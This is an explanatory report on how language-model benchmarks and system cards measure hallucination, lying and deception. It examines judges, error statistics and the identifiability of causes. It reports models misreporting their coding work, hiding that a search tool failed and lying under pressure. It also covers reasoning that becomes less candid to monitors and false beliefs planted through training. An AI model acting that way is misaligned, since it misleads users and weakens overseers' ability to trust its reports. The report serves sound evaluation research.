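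But pressure to lie changes the model's answer probabilities as well as its words. The lie will look like a sincere belief if the probe's score follows the new probabilities, but will stand out if the score still follows the probabilities under neutral conditions. Dingeto's finding that recognition stays high when a model hides an answer suggests that the lie will stand out. Yu and colleagues did not test their probes on models under pressure to lie, so the two results have not yet been tested together.

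## Which components do current evaluations mix together?

When Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, it ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis, but 15th for "non-hallucination rate". *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports both rankings, which come from scoring the same answers in two ways.

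Probes can't yet reliably tell a mistake from a lie, so almost every published error rate is a count of what models write. Several sources of error affect each count, and how much each matters depends on the kind of test.

### Short factual questions

AA-Omniscience tests models on single facts and lets them abstain. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The non-hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model avoids a wrong answer, usually by abstaining. A third measure, the index, is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong answers, per 100 questions. Fable 5 came first on the index too.

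The figures for these three models are invented, and each model faces 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Index | Non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 28 | 12 | 32 | 30% |
| Model B | 40 | 18 | 42 | 22 | 70% |
| Model C | 20 | 32 | 48 | −12 | 60% |

Model A leads on accuracy and on the index but comes last on the non-hallucination rate, so Fable 5's two rankings don't contradict each other. Model C gives more false answers than Model A and still has twice its non-hallucination rate, because that rate ignores how many questions a model gets right. The share of all questions that a model answers falsely, which is the score used in the sum over stages, combines the two measures:

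false answers = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − non-hallucination rate)

For Model A this is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. The first factor depends mostly on what the model can recall, and the second on how readily it guesses. The factors don't completely separate recall from guessing, because a cautious model also abstains on some questions it could have answered. GPT-5-mini did this until Kalai and colleagues told it to guess.

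Many reports give only the first factor. Google DeepMind (2025) cites a rise in accuracy on the SimpleQA Verified test, from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, as evidence of better "factuality". The remaining 27.9% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses could be false answers, abstentions or any mixture of the two, and the difference would matter a good deal to a user.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,000-question test as a measure of parametric knowledge, meaning what a model has stored in its parameters. The team built the test from OpenAI's SimpleQA by removing duplicates, balancing the topics and fixing wrong labels. Even with correct labels, a wrong answer can have several causes. If frontier models store nearly all the facts in a test but sometimes can't recall them, as Calderon and colleagues found for Wikipedia facts, the score measures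 recall at least as much as storage. A model that deliberately hid what it knew would also get the same score as one that didn't know the answers.

### Common misconceptions

Questions based on popular myths, such as those in TruthfulQA, are the tests most sensitive to falsehoods in the training text. But the text usually contains the correction as well as the myth, so a model that answers wrongly has often both copied a falsehood and failed to recall the correction. These errors are like the 50 disputed errors in the earlier worked example, where the cause assigned to each error depends on the order in which the causes are counted.

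A right answer can also have several causes. The model may have learned the correction from its training text, or post-training may have taught it to answer cautiously when a question sounds like a myth. It may also have seen TruthfulQA's questions, which have been online since 2021. The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness without answering anything, although the benchmark scores informativeness separately.

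### Long answers checked claim by claim

When evaluators split a long answer into claims, the error rate depends on whether they count claims or answers. The news site Aigazine reports both rates from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the safety and testing report published with the model. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. If errors in claims were independent, answers of about seven claims each would produce that gap.

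The error rate also depends on the number of claims the model makes. A short biography with five claims, one of them false, has an error rate of 20%. Adding fifteen safe claims, such as that the person was born and went to school, lowers the rate to 5%, although the false claim is still there. Post-training that makes answers longer could therefore lower the error rate per claim and raise the rate per answer without changing the model's knowledge. Post-training that makes answers vaguer could lower both rates.

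Copied falsehoods, recall failures and inventions count equally in an overall rate of false statements. Only a search of the training text, like the one in HALoGEN, begins to separate them.

### Questions that a model should decline

Some tests ask questions that have no good answer because the answer is unknown, the question leaves out something essential, or it assumes something false. AbstentionBench, the largest of these tests that Shi and colleagues discuss, draws on 20 datasets. Further training to improve reasoning made models an average of 24% worse at abstaining on it. Shi and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers discourages a model from recognising that a question has none. This is close to the argument about grading in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

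Tests that use unanswerable questions mainly measure how ready a model is to answer. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on them, so the score means little without a matching set of answerable questions.

Questions with false premises mix accuracy with honesty. Suppose a user asks about the meeting between Nietzsche and James Watt, and the model describes one. The model may not recall when the two men lived, which is an error of accuracy, or it may know that they never met and go along with the user anyway, which is an error of honesty. To tell these apart, an evaluator would have to ask the model separately whether the two men could have met.

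### Pressure tests

MASK includes a separate, neutral question, so its lie rate excludes most honest mistakes, though evasion and obedience to the prompt still affect it. Other pressure tests omit the neutral question and treat the situation as evidence of dishonesty.

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a consultant working for a start-up. One model plays the consultant and works through 14 linked tasks, such as analysing user research and planning a product launch. Another plays the supervisor and can send each piece of work back up to twice. About half the tasks include an event that adds pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrives within two weeks. GPT-5 then reads the whole record and marks each exchange as deceptive or not. Across 11 models, with 20 runs each, the average share of deceptive exchanges ranged from 21.4% for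 Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3.

GPT-5 is instructed to give a verdict of deception only where there is "a plausible intent to mislead for advantage". But Xu and colleagues explain that, because the events reward deception, they count "any deviation" related to the pressure as strategic falsification rather than hallucination. They therefore use the incentive in place of evidence about intent.

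In practice GPT-5 was less severe than that. In one run that a human expert checked, it treated a small arithmetic slip as an honest mistake but flagged a figure that the consultant model had inflated tenfold and supported with a false formula. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of three human experts on 155 exchanges (a kappa of 0.73). This shows that people who read the same record reach similar conclusions, but neither the experts nor GPT-5 had any measure of what the consultant model treated as true.

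Some of the flagged falsehoods could easily be confabulations. In one case, a Qwen model attributed 33% of customer losses to a particular cause and cited a document that doesn't contain that figure. Xu and colleagues present this as the end of a "chain of deception", but a model that fills gaps with plausible numbers would have written the same thing.

Models that needed more exchanges to finish their tasks also had higher deception rates (a correlation of 0.72 across models). Xu and colleagues take this to mean that less competent models are more likely to resort to deception. A simpler explanation is that less competent models make more mistakes, and the rule counts many of them as deception.

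The best evidence that incentives matter comes from varying the pressure. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate rose from 20.7% at the lowest level to 47.8% at the highest. GPT-4o's rose from 45.8% to 64.7% and then fell to 50.6% at the highest level, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude much. Even DeepSeek's increase has a second possible cause, because some events also take away information, which leaves the model more to make up. In the mild version of one event, the consultant learns that part of a survey is missing, and in the most severe version it learns that all the research results are lost.

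Xu and colleagues considered removing the events to get a baseline without incentives, but argued that the tasks and the aim of satisfying the supervisor would still give the model an incentive to make false statements. If so, we can't use any exchange in the simulation to measure how often the same model makes false statements by mistake.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the opposite rule. Its monitor, a small GPT-5 model, reads the question, the tested model's written reasoning, its answer and the correct answer. It flags deception only if there is evidence of an attempt to mislead, so a false answer alone is never enough. Unclear cases, ordinary errors, and deceptive plans that the tested model considered and rejected all count as not deceptive. When the instructions asked for a correct answer, the monitor flagged 8 to 27% of answers on MASK questions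 and 11 to 57% on another pressure test, DeceptionBench, depending on the model tested.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest of those rates, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B had one of the highest in LH-Deception, at 76.1%. The models and tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the rules. Measuring the rules' effect would require applying both to the same transcripts.

The stricter rule probably misses some lies, because it depends on written evidence of the model's intentions. As the accident at Google showed, training can remove that evidence without removing the behaviour. The rule also counts deception requested in the prompt, so a flagged answer may still result from following instructions.

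A thought experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) is a problem for both rules. A program flips two fair coins. The first decides whether it writes that it will or will not trade on insider information, and the second whether it writes that it will or will not admit this to the user. In a quarter of its outputs, the program writes that it will make the trade and not admit it, although no goal helped produce that text. An auditor who saw one of those outputs in a scenario with money at stake would probably call it deceptive under either rule. The auditor could detect the error by changing the stakes and running the program repeatedly, since the frequency of these outputs would stay the same.

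Asad and colleagues also found that "confidence" can mean two things. They asked models to rate how likely each answer was to be correct and, separately, how firmly they could defend it. Models that gave deceptive answers often rated them low for correctness but high for defence. When human readers compared two deceptive answers, they said in 78% of comparisons that they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher defence rating. A single confidence score could reflect either rating, but only the correctness rating is a rough guide to what the model treats as true.

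### The tests against the components

The table is a new classification. Its entries are judgements, not measurements, based on how each test works and how evaluators score it. "Strong" means that changing that component alone could move the score a lot.

| Test | Copied falsehood | Recall failure | Gap-filling confabulation | Readiness to abstain | Contradicting a belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
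| Short factual questions | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Common misconceptions | Strong | Strong | Weak | Some | Weak |
| Long answers, claim by claim | Some | Strong | Strong | Some | Weak |
| Questions to decline | Weak | Some | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Pressure, with a neutral question | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Pressure, without a neutral question | Some | Some | Strong | Some | Strong |

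Corpus errors and corpus lies share a column because none of these tests distinguishes them. Training-induced deception has no column of its own because a test of one finished model can't show whether training made a contradiction between statement and belief more likely. The last column covers any such contradiction.

Readiness to abstain affects every row. Teaching a model only to decline more often would probably improve its score on most of these tests, apart from plain accuracy. A single change in caution could lead a new model to give fewer false answers to short questions, decline more unanswerable ones and lie less on MASK, and these results could be mistaken for three separate signs of progress in knowledge and honesty.

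### Accuracy mistaken for honesty

LH-Deception treats some errors as lies. The opposite mistake, treating a low error rate as honesty, is easier to make because the word "truthful" is used for both. TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it makes no false claim. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview defines truthfulness as asserting only what the model believes to be true. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is untruthful by TruthfulQA's definition but truthful by Anthropic's.

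The same card treats honesty as a group of properties that also includes calibration (expressing the right amount of uncertainty) and not creating false impressions. It has separate tests for factual hallucinations, for "input hallucinations", which concern what the user supplied, and for how the model handles false premises and pressure to give in. Reporting these results separately is good practice, because a model could score as more honest on their average by learning more facts.

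### Two audits of the research

Kim and colleagues examined how researchers use the word "hallucination" in 91 papers on text models, all with that word in their titles and all from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as different from estimating uncertainty.

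The definition of hallucination can affect the measured rate more than the choice of model does. GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA is 20.8% if only false answers count, and 84% if abstentions count too.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of these papers. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. Nineteen thought the most important question about a hallucination is whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it and uses it wrongly. Yet 15% of the papers concluded that models need outside knowledge, and most of these had never tested whether rewording the question or changing the settings would fix the error. The sample is small, and people who agree with the distinction may have been more willing to reply. Still, the main problem seems to be that researchers don't measure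 these concepts separately, rather than that they disagree about them.

In the second audit, which is about deception, Shi and colleagues classified 50 benchmarks by whether the model misleads through fabrication (stating something false), omission, or "pragmatic distortion" (giving a false impression with a true statement).

| | Count in the text | Count from the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | All 50 | 49 |
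| Omission | 18%, or 9 | 10 |
| Pragmatic distortion | 3 | 3 |

The small mismatch is at least partly because the tables list AbstentionBench under omission only. A model can mislead people in two ways that most benchmarks ignore. A chatbot that tells an anxious user "many people take this supplement" has said nothing false, and a fact-checker would pass it. The sum over stages also misses such cases because it counts only false statements. Training that penalises falsehoods could therefore lower every term in the sum while replacing some of them with misleading truths.

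Of the benchmarks, 76% test for deception of users, 16% for deception of evaluators, and 6% for deception of developers or the training process. Shi and colleagues classify MASK as a benchmark of strategic deception, although it doesn't provide the evidence of an objective that they require for that label.

### What the numbers in system cards measure

Developers report these results in different places. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hallucinations in one section and deception of users in another, on alignment. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions a marked improvement in hallucination in its summary of the alignment assessment, next to sycophancy. Someone comparing the "alignment" of the two companies' models would be comparing different sets of components.

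The table adds a figure for Claude Fable 5 from Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a blog post that goes through Anthropic's card for that model. Both GPT-6 Astra ratios are for the model's highest reasoning setting.

| Model and test | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, conversations that users had flagged | Any factual error, or a repeat of the error the user flagged | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |
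| GPT-6 Astra, coding tasks | A misleading statement about the work in the final message | GPT-5.6 Sol failed four times as often |
| GPT-6 Astra, broken search tool | A final message that doesn't admit the search tool was unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often |
| Claude Fable 5, summaries of code | A dishonest summary | 4.6%, against 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The flagged conversations measure accuracy mixed with abstention and length. They also overrepresent errors that users can recognise, since a user would miss a convincing invention about an obscure topic. The conversations come from people who used OpenAI's earlier models. If those models included GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison favours Astra, because some questions were selected for Sol's mistakes.

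The other two OpenAI tests come closer to measuring honesty, since the model has the relevant facts in front of it. In the coding test, as in Anthropic's check of its training sessions, a false report may come from losing track of a long task. That explanation is less likely in the test with the broken search tool, but this test combines two failures. A model can give a correct answer from memory without saying that it couldn't search, or it can invent search results. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it in its products, so the rates don't show how often the model is dishonest in ordinary use.

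OpenAI has also counted behaviours other than false statements as deception. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it tested, although a needless question asserts nothing that could be true or false.

Google's cards offered less to compare, at least before Gemini 4. When Mashable asked why the Gemini cards had no data on hallucinations, a spokesperson said that Google rigorously measures helpfulness, tone and sycophancy, and that improving factuality is an ongoing effort. Knowing that a model is rarely sycophantic would do little to help a user estimate how often it invents a date.

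A model's results on different tests can be far apart without contradicting each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lied in 10.9% of cases on Anthropic's run of MASK, but 65.2% of its code summaries were dishonest. The tests differ in their tasks, their pressures and what they count, so neither figure is the model's general rate of dishonesty. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic rated the underlying model's misaligned behaviour as low and about the same as that of Claude Opus 4.8. That rating covers deception along with other conduct, such as helping users to do harm. It is compatible with Fable 5's 15th place on AA-Omniscience, because a model can guess too readily without being deceptive.

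Evaluations that judge a model by its reasoning also mix in how candid that reasoning is. OpenAI simulated the use of Astra on its staff's coding tasks and judged misbehaviour from the written reasoning. Astra got about 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The same card reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the difference may come from reduced candour. The fourfold improvement in coding reports is better evidence, because that test checks the final message for misleading statements, regardless of the reasoning before it.

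## How much of a reported rate is error in the evaluation itself?

Most rates in system cards and benchmarks come from a judge, usually a second language model that labels each reply true or false, or honest or deceptive. The judge's mistakes make up the last term, *S* − *D*, in the sum over stages. The worked examples so far have set this term to zero.

Some of these mistakes are random and would fall on different replies if the evaluator reran the test or reworded the judge's instructions. Averaging over several runs reduces their effect. It does not reduce systematic mistakes, such as when a judge classifies role-play as lying, because they recur in every run.

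### Variation between runs

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing treats each score as an overall average plus a series of shifts. The item (the question and its reply), the wording of the judge's instructions, the judge model and its temperature (how randomly it picks each token) each contribute a shift. Combinations of these factors add further shifts, called interactions. For example, two judges may flag the same number of replies but not the same ones, which is an interaction between item and judge. The rest of the score is noise, which changes when the same judge grades the same reply again. The variance of each shift is called a variance component.

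With *N* items, *V* wordings, *M* judges and *R* repetitions, and leaving out temperature and some interactions, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²(item)/*N* + σ²(wording)/*V* + σ²(judge)/*M* + σ²(item × judge)/(*N* × *M*) + σ²(noise)/(*N* × *V* × *M* × *R*)

(This version treats the judges as a random draw from all possible judges. Messing treats them as a deliberate choice and reports how much the choice matters.)

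Adding questions doesn't reduce the error from wording or judges, because *N* doesn't appear in those terms. Suppose the true lie rate is 5% and judges differ in severity with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 100 questions and one judge, the usual standard error is 2.2 points, but the real standard error is 3.7. With 10,000 questions, the usual standard error falls to 0.2 points, but the real one is still 3.0. Using three judges and 1,000 questions would lower the real standard error to 1.9 points.

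A reported margin of error can therefore become more misleading as a test gets more items. In one of Messing's simulations, the usual 95% interval contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and only 5% of the time with 2,000. Messing chose the variances to make the effect easy to see, so it may be smaller in real tests.

Messing took 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had three models judge whether each reply was safe. Each model judged every reply eight times under each combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures, which made 50,760 judgements and cost about $12. The interaction between item and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance in individual scores, while wording and temperature accounted for less than 5% each. The judges mostly agreed on how many replies were safe, but not on which borderline replies were. The interaction is the largest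 component whether the analysis uses probabilities or log-odds, but its share rises to 87% with log-odds.

Evaluators can use these components to plan a better test before paying for it. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error on the 141 items by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full experiment cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduced the standard error by only another 3%. A pilot with 30 items, two wordings and three repetitions takes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. Messing finds that this is enough to identify the largest component, but measuring disagreement between judges also requires at least two judges on some of the items.

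Ordinary standard errors were 43% too small in the safety test and 57% too small on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark. A reported margin of ±4 points on the safety test should have been about ±7.

A developer can also exploit this variation by trying several set-ups and publishing the best result. In a simulation based on the safety data, this improved the score by about six percentage points, which is more than the whole lie rate some developers now report.

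### Judges that repeat the same mistake

The method measures how much scores vary, not whether they are right. As with polls, averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. In another of Messing's tests, language models judged which country 50 replies favoured, and single set-ups matched the majority view of nine human raters between 66% and 84% of the time. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80%, better than most single set-ups but still wrong on a fifth of the replies, if the human majority was right. (The raters often disagreed with one another.)

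The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that some studies have found biases in judges that appear distinct from random noise. For example, judges tend to give higher grades to models from their own family and can prefer longer replies.

To work out how such errors change a reported rate, we need two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of lies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest replies that it passes. Take 1,000 replies of which 50 are lies, and a judge that is right 90% of the time on both. It flags 45 of the 50 lies. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest replies. The report gives a lie rate of 140 in 1,000, or 14%, when the true rate is 5%. In general,

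reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

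Here that is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%.

The same judge does much more damage to a rare behaviour than to a common one:

| True lie rate | Reported lie rate | Share of flagged replies that are lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

As with probes for lies, false alarms outnumber real detections when lies are rare. They also make progress harder to see. If a developer halved the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 14% to 12%. This error therefore affects estimates of rare components of the decomposition, such as deception, more than estimates of common ones, such as recall failure on obscure facts.

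The opposite problem is a judge that misses most of what it should flag. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents that carry out transactions for customers. If such a judge reports no failures, the true rate could be almost anything, because a judge that detects nothing also reports zero. xAI's lie rate of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 shows that the judge rarely flagged honest replies, since frequent false alarms would have raised it, but it doesn't show how many lies the judge missed. If the judge caught one lie in five and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 3.4%.

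### An audit of flagged claims

Checking a judge model's decisions by hand is slow, so few evaluators do it thoroughly. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, reviewed all 606 claims that a judge model had marked as contradicting European heart guidelines.

| What the audit found | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| Real hallucination | 284 |
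| Mistake by the checking model | 235 |
| Claim that differs because it follows another source | 50 |
| Claim that matches a different version of the guidelines | 37 |

Fewer than half of the flags were real hallucinations, so a count of the flags would have been about twice the number of real detections. The checker also caught only 36 to 41% of the real hallucinations in a single run. In a total count, the misses and false alarms partly cancel, as omissions and duplicates did in the 2020 census. An overall hallucination rate could therefore be roughly right even though most of the flags behind it were wrong, and any breakdown of the errors by cause would be unreliable.

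### Why one agreement figure is not enough

Many studies validate their judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Ren and colleagues report 86.4% agreement for MASK. The correction needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately, and these can't be calculated from the agreement rate alone, which mixes them in proportions that depend on how many of the checked replies were lies.

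Suppose people check 1,000 replies, of which 400 are lies, and disagree with the judge on 136. In a later test, the judge reports a lie rate of 40%. These invented cases all have 86.4% agreement:

| Where the judge's 136 errors fall | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected lie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on lies | 66% | 100% | 61% |
| Evenly on lies and honest replies | 86.4% | 86.4% | 36% |
| All on honest replies | 100% | 77% | 22% |

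MASK also has outcomes for evasion and for having no belief, so a full correction would require the rate at which the judge confuses each outcome with each of the others. The human labels may also be wrong. In the lie-detector study by Hopkins and colleagues, for instance, a second review changed about a quarter of the original labels.

### What the correction costs

Estimating sensitivity and specificity takes a calibration set, a group of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. Its size limits the precision of the corrected rate, however many replies the judge grades afterwards. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

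[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

where *p* is the reported rate among *n* replies, *θ* is the corrected rate, *q*₁ is the sensitivity estimated from *m*₁ lies, and *q*₀ is the specificity estimated from *m*₀ honest replies.

For a 5% lie rate, nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from estimating the judge's specificity. If people label 200 random replies, about 190 will be honest. With the 90% judge, the corrected rate then has a standard error of about 2.7 points, even if the judge grades a million more replies. Counting the lies in those 200 replies without using the judge gives a standard error of 1.5 points.

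Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when adding a judge improves on human labels alone. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity meets it only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, whatever the true rate. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. When lies are rare, the judge therefore has to be very accurate for this form of the correction to be worth using. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human estimate and uses the judge's labels only to the extent that they reduce the variance.

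The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set and the test, though the share of lies can differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when evaluators calibrate a judge on one model and reuse the calibration for another. Suppose two models both lie 5% of the time. The judge has 90% specificity on the first model's replies and 95% on the second's, perhaps because the judge and the second model come from the same family. The reported rates are 14% and 9.25%. Correcting both with the first model's figures gives 5% for the first and −0.9% for the second, so the second appears never to lie.

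On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Fiedler found that a comparison using one shared calibration for two models picked the wrong one as more accurate, with an interval that made the result look reliable. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. With Mistral Large as the judge, this quantity was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler recommends measuring it separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

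### Wrong answer keys

A judge that compares answers with a key will also repeat the key's mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found label errors in fifteen benchmarks. In one arithmetic problem, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The question asks how many he brought, which is 6, but the key lists 9.

When Haas and colleagues turned SimpleQA into SimpleQA Verified, they recorded how correcting the answer key affected one model's score. They removed or corrected questions whose sources conflicted and accepted a range of values for numerical answers. These changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions it attempted, from 54.0 to 58.4. The researchers then dropped questions that every leading model got right, which lowered the score to 55.6. Part of the difference between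 scores on the old and new versions therefore comes from which questions were kept.

Errors in the answer key matter most for strong models. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a model with a true error rate of 40% looks slightly worse than it is, while a perfect model appears to get 3% wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a medical example. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer key for 612 questions, mostly ones on which leading models disagreed or that all twelve tested models had missed, and a second review upheld 125 of its objections. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their order. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.9%, which cuts its apparent error rate by nearly a quarter. Because a language model did the auditing, its objections also need checking.

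A wrong answer key can also hide an error. If the person who wrote the key relied on the same mistaken page that a model learned from, the model's false answer counts as correct.

Even with a correct answer key, the grader can put an answer in the wrong category. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean factual benchmark, found that the grader too readily labelled wrong answers as "not attempted". One question asked for a painter's courtesy name, and the model described a different painter without giving a courtesy name. Labelling such a reply as an abstention makes a model that invents answers look cautious. Accuracy stays the same, so checking accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

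### Which questions the margin of error covers

A margin of error also depends on what the evaluator is trying to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that are both often called "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy covers the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy covers all the questions of that kind that the test might have included. Deming drew a similar distinction between one box of bolts and the machine that makes them.

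The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*, suits generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy it gives an interval that is too wide, because it includes variation from sampling questions even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the publication, points out that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. NIST advises stating which accuracy a result describes, choosing an interval that matches it, and disclosing the assumptions of the statistical model.

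For MASK, even an interval for generalized accuracy would cover only other prompts designed to make models lie.

Keller and colleagues also recommend using statistical models to estimate each question's difficulty, which they did for 22 language models on three benchmarks. On one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. Different questions may be hard for people and for language models, but unexpected difficulty can also be a sign of a flawed question. In the medical audit, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer to 94 of the questions that every model got wrong according to the key. The auditor's objection to the key stood for 59 of those 94.

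## Which components can be measured separately, and with what study?

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. A judge's sensitivity is identifiable because people can estimate it as precisely as they need by labelling more replies. But no number of questions put to the model would determine what share of its false answers began as lies, so that share is not identifiable.

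### Two worlds with the same training text

Neither testing a model nor searching its training text can distinguish a corpus lie from a corpus error, because the two differ only in what the author believed. Suppose a web page states that a supplement cures anxiety. The author may have made up the claim to sell the supplement, or may have misread a trial and believed it. If the page, the rest of the corpus, and the developers' choices are the same in both cases, including the random numbers used in training, then training produces the same model. The model's answers and hidden states are therefore the same, and so are the results of any search of the corpus.

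The argument holds the words fixed, but liars might still write differently from honest people on average, which would give a statistical hint. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years. A model using five signs of obscure writing, such as jargon and abstract wording, classified 60.7% of the papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A model using more than 100 features of the language reached 71.6%. But the comparison papers were genuine research, not honest mistakes, so the study can't show that wording separates a lie from an error. The larger model is also a weak filter. It caught 75% of the fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 32% of the others, so if 7% of a collection were fraudulent, only about 15% of the flagged papers would be.

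Better evidence comes from outside the text: court findings, leaked instructions, or the notices that journals publish when they retract a paper. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for retracted papers in peS2o, the scientific part of the Dolma training text. The search found about 12,200, and nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction for 79% of them. The notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the papers found and fabricated or falsified data for 7%. These figures separate mistakes from lies only roughly, since many notices give several reasons, and some other reasons, such as manipulated images (17%), can also involve deceit. A notice also applies to a whole paper, and a fraudulent paper contains many true sentences.

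Corrections to European Union law are the opposite case, because a wrong figure in one language version of a directive is almost certainly a slip. Gracia could test 2,082 such corrections in a public legal dataset, and for 1,989 of them (95.5%) the dataset still contained the uncorrected text. The study's main weakness is that an AI model made nearly all the readings.

However, knowing that a passage is wrong doesn't show that a model learned the mistake. Gracia asked five models 59 questions about serious corrections. When the models committed to one version, they gave the wrong one 45% of the time, about what guessing would produce. A model trained on the legal text preferred the uncorrected passage in 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the model it was built from.

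### A falsehood trained into every context

The effects of post-training can be hard to detect for a similar reason. Suppose a base model correctly answers that a company's drug has caused liver damage, and the company then trains the assistant to deny it in every wording, role and language. MASK would score the assistant as honest because it gives the same denial to neutral questions and under pressure. A model trained only on the company's brochures would look the same, but the base model's answer could distinguish the two cases.

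*Believe It or Not* comes close to this case. In the main experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents supporting a single false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). The model mostly kept to the false claim even when a prompt told it that its recent training was false and asked what it actually believed. It also kept to the claim when a second model argued with it for four turns. An ordinary truth probe scored the planted claims as true and the real facts as false. In a smaller Llama model, probes built to find planted falsehoods caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones. Planted claims that contradict basic science were much less robust.

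Researchers who have the earlier version of the model can expose the change with one question about cakes. If they don't know what to ask, they can compare the two versions' internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the difference in activity on the first few tokens of unrelated web pages points to the subject of the training. An AI agent that could see these differences was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only question the models. But mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed this trace, so it may be faint in a real assistant.

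Training that misses some contexts is easier to detect. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. The models answered more truthfully when the prompt left out the usual chat formatting or included examples of truthful answers, although no technique removed every falsehood.

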